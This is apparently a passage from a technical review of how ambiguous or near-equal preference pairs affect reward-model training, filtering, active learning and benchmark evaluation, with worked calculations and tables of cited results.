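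| Training data | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Lead for the better, shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pairs only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear pairs only | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Both | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Both, but 70% choose the longer of two equal answers | 1.35 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Annotators' choices in the clear pairs could reflect either quality or length, so the model weights the two equally. The close pairs show that length made no difference. The model needs both sets to recognise the better answer when it is shorter. In the last row, annotators again tend to choose the longer answer, which reduces the benefit of adding the close pairs but doesn't remove it. Adding them would make the model worse only if annotators chose the longer of two equal answers more than 75% of the time.

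Wang and colleagues retrained a reward model on larger and larger subsets of real data, starting with the strongest pairs. They report that validation accuracy did not decline during training as long as the subset contained no wrongly labelled pairs. When they started with the weakest pairs instead, the model needed a great deal of good data to overcome the bad labels. This suggests that wrong labels do most of the harm and that near-equal pairs do little when the model also trains on clear pairs, but it doesn't show that near-equal pairs helped.

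### A simulation with overwritten preferences

In a simulation, researchers know the true reward, so they don't have to decide whether annotators or GPT-4 were right. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons in which each "prompt" is a list of ten random numbers with two possible responses. They trained small networks on 16,384 comparisons. For between 10% and 80% of the samples, they replaced the true preference probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 and used that value to draw the label.

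The researchers measured regret, which is the true reward lost by always choosing the response that the learned model scores higher. Both regret and its variation between runs rose with the share of overwritten samples. The pattern held for three reward functions and two models of how people choose. The researchers take this as support for careful curation, and possibly for filtering out ambiguous samples.

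However, no version of the experiment filters out the overwritten samples. These samples also differ from naturally close pairs, because overwriting leaves the true rewards unchanged. In the main setup, two responses can differ by as much as 4 points, and at that gap the better one should win 98% of the time. After the overwriting it wins about half the time, which would be accurate only if the two responses were equally good.

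Dropping the overwritten samples would help if a developer could identify them. When 80% of samples are overwritten, training on all of them preserves about 4% of the original information about small score differences, while training only on the rest preserves 20%. When 10% are overwritten, the figures are 81% and 90%. These results support deleting false labels, but they don't apply to comparisons between responses that really are close.

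Luo and colleagues also prove a result about clear preferences. Their parameter α describes how rarely the best response is only slightly ahead of an alternative, with 0 for no guarantee and values near 1 for a best response that almost always wins clearly. Leaving constants aside, their upper bound on regret is

```
(squared error in the scores)^(1 / (3 − 2α))
```

A squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 when α is 0, and a bound close to 0.001 when α approaches 1. When the best response is much better than the others, small errors in the scores don't change which response ranks highest.

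Developers can't meet this condition by removing close pairs from the training data, even though the researchers describe it as a sign of high-quality comparison data. The condition concerns the prompts on which the model has to choose, and removing comparisons doesn't change those prompts.

### Half of the data against all of it

Another way to find doubtful pairs is to track how their loss changes during training. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) recorded each pair's loss over several passes through the data. They call a pair robust if its loss stays low, non-robust if its loss is high and its accuracy low, and ambiguous if its loss fluctuates and its predictions are close to random. In the ambiguous group, they found several pairs whose responses people also have trouble telling apart.

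They trained reward models on half-size subsets of each kind and on the full dataset, then used each reward model to train a policy. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with reference answers.

| Reward model's training data | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Robust subset | 40.7% / 37.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 18.0% / 17.7% |
| Full dataset | 32.0% / 43.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 39.0% / 20.7% |
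| Non-robust subset | 20.3% / 49.7% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 46.0% / 20.0% |
| Ambiguous subset | 25.3% / 27.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 58.7% / 18.0% |

A reward model trained on the robust subset produced a better policy than one trained on the full dataset, with a large gap on harmlessness. This is stronger evidence for leaving out ambiguous pairs than a test of those pairs alone, because it compares the filtered dataset with the unfiltered one. But the robust subset excludes both non-robust and ambiguous pairs, so the gain may come entirely from removing wrong labels. Training on robust and ambiguous pairs together would have separated the two effects.

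The non-robust row is also odd. If those labels were mostly backwards, a policy trained to follow them should lose badly, but on harmlessness it won 34% of comparisons and lost 20%. Perhaps many of the labels were correct but hard to learn, or the policy changed too little for the labels to matter. On helpfulness, the ambiguous subset produced far more losses than the non-robust one, which doesn't fit the Fudan results, where the suspect labels did worse than the near-equal pairs. The two studies may not actually conflict, because they sorted pairs differently and one measured the reward model's accuracy while the other measured the quality of the policy's answers.

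Zhang and colleagues then built a filter that works during training, using two reward models trained side by side. In each batch, each model selects the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on those. The filter discards 20% of each batch, or 30% when the researchers expect many wrong labels. Before each pass, the researchers sort the data from the largest score gap to the smallest, so both models train on easy pairs first.

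They compared this with an ordinary reward model and with methods that keep every pair, including cDPO, which smooths the labels, and rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed rate of flipped labels. They flipped some training labels at random to simulate mistakes. The table gives average accuracy over five tests for reward models trained on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Skywork's data.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary | Smoothing (cDPO) | Corrected loss (rDPO) | Filtering by two models |
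|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 74.1% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 69.9% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 62.8% | 61.9% | 62.3% | 68.2% |

Filtering out pairs beat smoothing their labels at every level of error. The rows with flipped labels mainly show how each method handles mistakes, since randomly flipping a clear pair's label makes it clearly wrong. The top row is more relevant to ambiguity because its only doubtful labels were already in the data, and there filtering beat smoothing by more than four points. On HH-RLHF, the model trained with filtering also predicted the dataset's own held-out labels better than the ordinary model did (72.4% against 68.1%), so the gain doesn't depend on preferring another judge to the annotators.

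Even so, the filter probably removes few near-equal pairs. A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69, while a pair whose labelled winner scores 2.20 lower than the other response has a loss of 2.30, so the filter first discards pairs whose scores contradict their labels. In HH-RLHF, Wang and colleagues' ten models gave the rejected response the higher score in about a quarter of the pairs. If the proportion is similar here, a filter that discards a fifth of each batch will take that fifth from such pairs and leave most near-ties in the training data.

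Using a reward model to filter the labels it learned from is circular. A single model that filtered batches by its own loss did worst of all the versions tested, scoring 67.6% on RewardBench with 40% of labels flipped, compared with 74.4% for the full method. A model that has learned a wrong pattern keeps the pairs that fit the pattern and drops the ones that could correct it. Two models trained on the same data can still share a mistake, though, and both will discard a minority's preferences if most annotators disagree.

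### Auditing preference datasets with a separate reward model

A reward model from another source avoids part of this problem. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used one to check five public preference datasets. In four of them, the model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The exception was a dataset of code, where good and bad responses are often easier to tell apart.

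The researchers removed every pair whose label disagreed with the reward model's scores, then trained policies on the rest with DPO. The table shows average scores on 14 benchmarks for a Llama model with eight billion parameters, which scored 50.1 before this training.

| Dataset | All pairs | Contradicted pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 54.9 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 53.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 52.9 |
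| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 |

For UltraFeedback, the filter more than doubled the improvement over the starting model, from 1.3 points to 2.8, though the gains look small in absolute terms. All five datasets benefited, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Most of the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code, where a label that contradicts a good reward model is quite likely to be wrong. These benchmarks can't show whether the filter also removed legitimate preferences about tone or length.

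The same filter did badly as the only selection step for a mixture of all five datasets, where the score was 51.7, lower than for TuluDPO alone. A recipe that combined it with prompt-quality filters and a better balance of tasks reached 56.0. Without the filter, the same recipe scored 52.9. The mix of tasks seems to matter at least as much as label quality, so a filter that happens to delete more pairs from one kind of task could help or harm for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

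Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some of the contradicted labels come from nearly identical responses, where the choice was arbitrary. Their filter handles such pairs badly because it considers only which response scores higher. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, annotators chose the shorter answer in half of them, and the reward model slightly favours the longer answer every time. The filter removes the 500 pairs in which the shorter answer won and keeps the other 500. The remaining pairs teach the policy that the longer answer always wins, whereas the full set would have taught it that length doesn't matter.

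## What is lost when hard comparisons are removed, and whether tests can show it

Djuhera and colleagues' filter skewed its data because it deleted pairs according to which answer had won. The seemingly safer approach of deleting every ambiguous pair, whichever answer won, can still change what the reward model learns, because ambiguous pairs often show that people don't care about a difference they can see.

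### How exclusion can double a taste for length

Suppose half of the pairs in a dataset are clear and half are ambiguous. The longer answer wins 80% of the clear pairs and 50% of the ambiguous ones. A reward model that sees only which answer is longer has a single number to learn, the score advantage of the longer answer. The longer answer wins 65% of all pairs, so the best-fitting advantages are

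```
all pairs:          log(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62
clear pairs only:   log(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39
```

Leaving out the ambiguous pairs more than doubles the advantage, even though the deleted labels contained no mistakes and favoured neither long nor short answers. Recording these pairs as ties gives 0.62, the same as keeping one vote for each.

Training the policy magnifies the difference. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, and η = 5 in the objective from the first section, an advantage of 0.62 leads to odds of 22 to 1 for the longer answer, and an advantage of 1.39 leads to odds of 1,024 to 1.

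Exclusion raises some score differences more than others, so a developer can't fully offset it with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. Score differences for qualities that rarely appear in ambiguous pairs barely change. Suppose the dataset also has clear pairs in which a correct answer is compared with a wrong one of the same length, and annotators choose the correct one 90% of the time. Exclusion removes none of these pairs, so the advantage of being correct stays at 2.20, while the advantage of being longer rises from 0.62 to 1.39. When the correct answer is the shorter one, its lead therefore falls from 1.58 to 0.81, and the predicted share of annotators who would choose it falls from 83% to 69%.

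The distortion grows as clear pairs become rarer. If only a fifth of the pairs are clear, the longer answer wins 56% of all comparisons, so its advantage in log-odds should be 0.24, but the estimate from the clear pairs alone is still 1.39.

### When dropping pairs does no harm

The example assumes plenty of data, and annotators who don't tend to choose the longer answer when they are indifferent. If they chose it in 70% of the ambiguous pairs, the full dataset would give an advantage of 1.10, and keeping those pairs would remove much less of the distortion. The example also assumes that the policy will produce answers like the ones in the deleted pairs, because otherwise their scores don't matter.

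The most important assumption is that the reward model can detect only length. Suppose it can also detect quality, and longer answers win most clear pairs only because they are usually better. Then the clear pairs in which the shorter answer is better train the model not to reward length itself. It will give two equally good answers similar scores without having trained on such a pair, so excluding ambiguous pairs only reduces the amount of training data.

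This defence works for filters that select pairs by what the responses contain. Filters that select by the votes themselves distort even a perfect reward model. Suppose 60% of people prefer the long necklace answer, three annotators label each of many similar pairs, and the developer keeps only unanimous pairs. The learned difference is

```
log(0.6³ / 0.4³) = 3 × log(0.6 / 0.4) = 1.22
```

which is three times the correct 0.41, and also twice the 0.61 that a majority vote of three would give. In general, requiring n unanimous votes multiplies the difference by n. Filters that tolerate some disagreement, such as NVIDIA's, should inflate it less.

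Real reward models use more than length, but they may rely on it heavily. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tracked how confidently a reward model predicted the label of each training pair over several passes through the data. In most of the pairs it predicted confidently and correctly, the longer answer was the one labelled better. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. A filter that discards labels contradicting a reward model would therefore tend to delete the examples that show when a shorter answer is better.

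The 80% in the example is probably too high for most data. Oprea and Bâra found that chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length alone could not separate the two. But a small skew can still matter, because earlier studies cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length skew in the preference data. The same paper reports that balancing the data by length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators really do favour the longer response. Some of the preference for longer responses is therefore legitimate, and neither a filter nor a blanket correction can show how much.

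### What the filters tend to remove

Removing hard comparisons seems especially likely to remove borderline refusals and requests that call for a clarifying question. Zhang and colleagues used their five-class distributional reward model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests on which an LLM judge grades the answers. For each prompt, they averaged the reward model's disagreement scores over answers from the five top-ranked language models. Of the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 led some models to comply and others to refuse, and 8 were underspecified.

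In the preference datasets that the same researchers coded by hand, only about 5% of disagreements arose because one response complied and the other refused. The samples differ, but the contrast suggests that a filter aimed at the strongest disagreements would remove a disproportionate share of comparisons involving refusals. The researchers didn't train a policy without these prompts, so it is only an inference that such a policy would handle refusals worse.

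The argument that removing hard comparisons hurts people with minority preferences rests on a calculation. If 20% of people prefer short answers and a developer keeps only pairs with three unanimous votes, short answers win 1.5% of the remaining pairs. A single-score reward model would rank the long answer first with or without this filter. The filter hurts the minority when a short answer is better in some other way, because that quality then has to outweigh an exaggerated preference for length.

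As the policy improves, more comparisons are between good answers of similar quality, as Meta found when collecting comparisons for Llama 2. A developer who keeps only comparisons above a fixed threshold for clarity will therefore keep less of each new batch, and a growing share of the training data will come from older and worse responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *RewardBench 2* when they tested how well reward models pick the best of 16 answers. They used a weaker model to write the answers, because stronger models got so many right that the choice hardly mattered.

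An experiment by Christiano and colleagues shows why that could be a problem. They trained some reward models only on comparisons from the beginning of training. As the policy changed, these reward models captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. A filter would remove only the close comparisons, though, and the later pairs with a clear winner might be enough to prevent this kind of failure.

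### Seeking out uncertain pairs

Researchers in active learning do nearly the opposite of exclusion and spend the labelling budget on the pairs that are hardest for the model to predict. These pairs look much like the ones that other researchers leave out. One common rule, which *CoAct* (2026) uses as a baseline, selects the samples on which the Bradley-Terry prediction is least certain.

Part of the conflict disappears once a model's uncertainty is separated from human ambiguity. Suppose three reward models predict how many people will prefer answer A. For one pair all three predict 50%. For another they predict 10%, 50% and 90%. The average is 50% both times, but the models agree that the first pair is a close call, and they don't know what people think of the second. Measured as entropy in bits, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

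```
total = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between models

first pair:    1 = 1.00 + 0.00
second pair:   1 = 0.65 + 0.35
```

Models can agree that annotators would split on a pair, which suggests aleatoric uncertainty, or they can disagree with each other about the pair, which suggests epistemic uncertainty. More votes can settle a pair the models disagree about, and the result may be 90 to 10. If the models agree on a split and are right, more votes will only confirm it. A rule that picks the smallest score gaps can select both kinds of pair, while a rule based on disagreement between models selects only the pairs they disagree about.

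In 2017, Christiano and colleagues generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and selected for labeling those on which the predictions of three reward models they had trained varied most. They called this method a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Human ambiguity can't explain that result, because in this experiment a program answered the queries using the true reward and returned a tie only when the rewards were equal. The pairs with the most disagreement may have been unrepresentative of the policy's usual behavior. The researchers thought a better method would estimate how much each answer would contribute to the final result.

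Newer methods measure uncertainty more carefully. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty in the reward model and asks for labels on pairs that combine high epistemic uncertainty with high predicted reward. On simulated robot tasks, it learned from fewer interactions on average than earlier methods. But it also uses uncertainty to plan the robot's movements, so the choice of queries may explain only part of the gain. A program again supplied the labels.

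*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) generates candidate answers with 30 open language models and uses the spread of an ensemble's scores to help choose which pairs to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that its uncertainty-based selection consistently beat earlier methods, both in the reward model's accuracy and in its ability to pick the best of several answers.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection of pairs in online DPO, in which the current policy writes the responses and a judge model labels them. For policies of up to seven billion parameters, active selection gave no consistent advantage in win rate, and each round of selecting and updating took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help when training was fragile. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness data under two of the judges, it lost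 an average of 10 to 12 points on general benchmarks with random selection, because some runs collapsed, and almost nothing with active selection.

That study provides little evidence about ambiguous pairs, however. Its method first selects the prompts on which the policy's answers vary most, then takes the pairs with the largest difference in reward. The second step is closer to Lin and colleagues' filter than to a search for close calls. Selecting clear pairs didn't beat selecting at random, which is a mild reason for caution about excluding ambiguous ones.

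A developer can also send pairs that the reward model is uncertain about to a stronger language model, as *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) does during policy training. This makes sense when the reward model lacks knowledge, as with the Sieve of Eratosthenes. If people disagree about a refusal, the stronger model will give a confident answer, but the comparison will still be ambiguous.

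A developer could also use active selection and exclusion in sequence, first buying labels for the pairs on which the models disagree, then deciding what to do with those on which people disagree too.

### How a test can favour one treatment

The most common test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs. In the length example, accuracy can't show the harm from exclusion, because both reward models always score the longer answer higher and so get the same pairs right. The average loss also depends on how confident the predictions are, so it differs between the two models, but which one has the lower loss depends on the test set.

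| Test | Trained on all pairs | Trained on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clear pairs | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 65% | 65% |
| Average loss on clear pairs (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Average loss on all pairs (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.71 |

A developer who removes ambiguous comparisons from both the training set and the test set will conclude that exclusion helped. If they remove them only from the training set, they will conclude the opposite, even though both measurements are correct.

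Many tests deliberately use comparisons with a clear winner. In one part of *RewardBench* (2024), the preferred answers come from GPT-4 Turbo, which won 97.7% of its comparisons on the source benchmark, and the rejected ones come from Alpaca 7B, which won 26.5%. Malik and colleagues built a harder successor but still left out much of the ambiguity. They removed around 30% of the factuality items because two LLM judges disagreed on them. They also excluded underspecified requests and subjective matters from the safety items, to avoid taking sides in debates about how models should behave. These choices are sensible for a benchmark, but a reward model's score on it can't show whether training without such requests did any damage.

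There is good evidence that accuracy is still a useful measure. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 votes on them from Chatbot Arena users. Of the reward model measures they compared, accuracy on human preferences best predicted the votes, even though they had excluded every pair that the user called a tie. Scores on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.77 with the votes, while scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated negatively with the votes among these strong reward models.

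This test excluded ties but kept close pairs whenever the user picked a winner, and no reward model or LLM judge reached 70% accuracy. The experiment also couldn't show whether reward models exaggerated score differences. Each reward model ranked 16 answers, and DPO trained on the top answer paired with another chosen by rank. The policy never received the scores, so doubling every score difference would have produced the same training data.

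Malik and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. The policies performed about equally well when trained with suitable reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the team's benchmark. A treatment of ambiguous pairs that gains two or three points of accuracy may therefore not improve the policy, which is another reason not to rely on such small differences.

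### Questions with several right answers

The same benchmark tests ties directly with 102 prompts that have many equally valid answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers.

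Suppose the correct colours score from 3.5 for "violet" up to 5, and the best wrong answer scores 1. The gap of 2.5 is larger than the spread of 1.5, so the reward model passes both parts. If "red" scored 7 instead, the ranking would still be right and ordinary accuracy would still be perfect. But the model would fail the second part, because the spread between "red" and "violet" would be 3.5, which is larger than the gap between "violet" and the best wrong answer.

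Twenty-one leading reward models and LLM judges scored between 67.2 and 90.6 on this test. A model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series had the best average over the whole benchmark but scored 81.2 on ties, below several models with lower averages. Three other models in the series scored between 67 and 73 on ties.

Their training data may be responsible, but none of the comparisons below isolates the effect of keeping or dropping ambiguous pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that keeps labels when two reward models agree with them and flips contradicted ones, which should leave few conflicting labels. But the best Skywork model also beat its predecessor, which had the same size and base model and scored 74.1. Model size and training settings matter a great deal too. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model scored 87.6 when trained on two datasets together, compared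 with 62.4 and 56.0 on each alone. For another model, extra passes through the data lowered the tie score at a high learning rate and raised it at a lower one.

The tie scores also correlated less with performance on other tasks than most parts of the benchmark did. The researchers point out that none of those tasks directly requires this skill, so the weaker correlation doesn't make it worthless. The method probably contributed too, because each reward model picked the best of 16 answers, mostly to questions with a definite solution, where it doesn't matter which of several correct answers comes first. Arbitrary preferences should have an effect in reinforcement learning, where a policy could learn to say "red" every time.

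Even a perfect score on tie prompts would leave most kinds of ambiguity untested. These prompts have several answers that everyone agrees are correct, such as "red" and "green", so they don't test cases where people disagree, such as whether a refusal is correct. Tie prompts are also easy to leave out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops all 102 of them because its evaluation needs one chosen answer and three rejected ones for each prompt.

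### Judges that pick a winner anyway

Most of the studies that compared treatments by their effect on the policy used an LLM judge to compare the answers. Zhang and colleagues tested how such a judge behaves when people disagree. They used a standard prompt from Chatbot Arena's developers, which allows the judge to declare a tie. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge named a winner.

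| How annotators voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significantly preferred opposite responses | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about pairs that annotators disagreed on as about pairs they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat less decisive when annotators disagreed, except where their disagreement was strongest. Such a judge gives little credit to a policy that has learned to favour neither side when annotators disagree.

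When annotators were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it chose the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help 77% of the time and the one that flatly stated it couldn't comply 22%. In a separate test on underspecified prompts, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and answers that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

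The results were even more lopsided on the divisive WildBench prompts, where the judge preferred the compliant answer in all 21 cases in which models differed over whether to refuse. In six of the underspecified cases, a model asked for clarification, and it lost in five. Six cases are very few, and a clarifying question can be a bad answer if the user's meaning is fairly obvious. The judge's preferences may also match those of most users. But if a developer wants its model to ask when a request is unclear, this test will lower the model's score for doing so.

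This affects how much the earlier experiments can show about excluding hard comparisons. Suppose one policy is trained on all the comparisons and sometimes asks which reading of "Pretend you are a postgresql server" the user meant. Another is trained only on the clear pairs and always picks a reading. An LLM judge will probably prefer the second policy, regardless of which one users would prefer.

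Zhang and colleagues propose that general capability tests use only items on which people largely agree, and that benchmark authors use distributional reward models to find and remove the divisive ones. This is reasonable for a capability test, because someone comparing two models' general ability doesn't want the result to depend on how each company handles borderline requests.

The argument doesn't apply to training. Removing the video game request from a benchmark only leaves the model's answer unmeasured, but removing it from the training data makes the policy's answer depend on the remaining comparisons. If those include many clearly dangerous requests where the refusal won, the policy may refuse the game designer too. If most are ordinary requests where the helpful answer won, it may comply with requests it should refuse.

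Removing the same prompts from both training and testing would hide either outcome. Developers who adopt the proposal could instead move the divisive prompts to a separate test and record how often each policy complies, refuses or asks a question. They could then compare those rates with the behaviour they want, without asking a judge to choose the better response.
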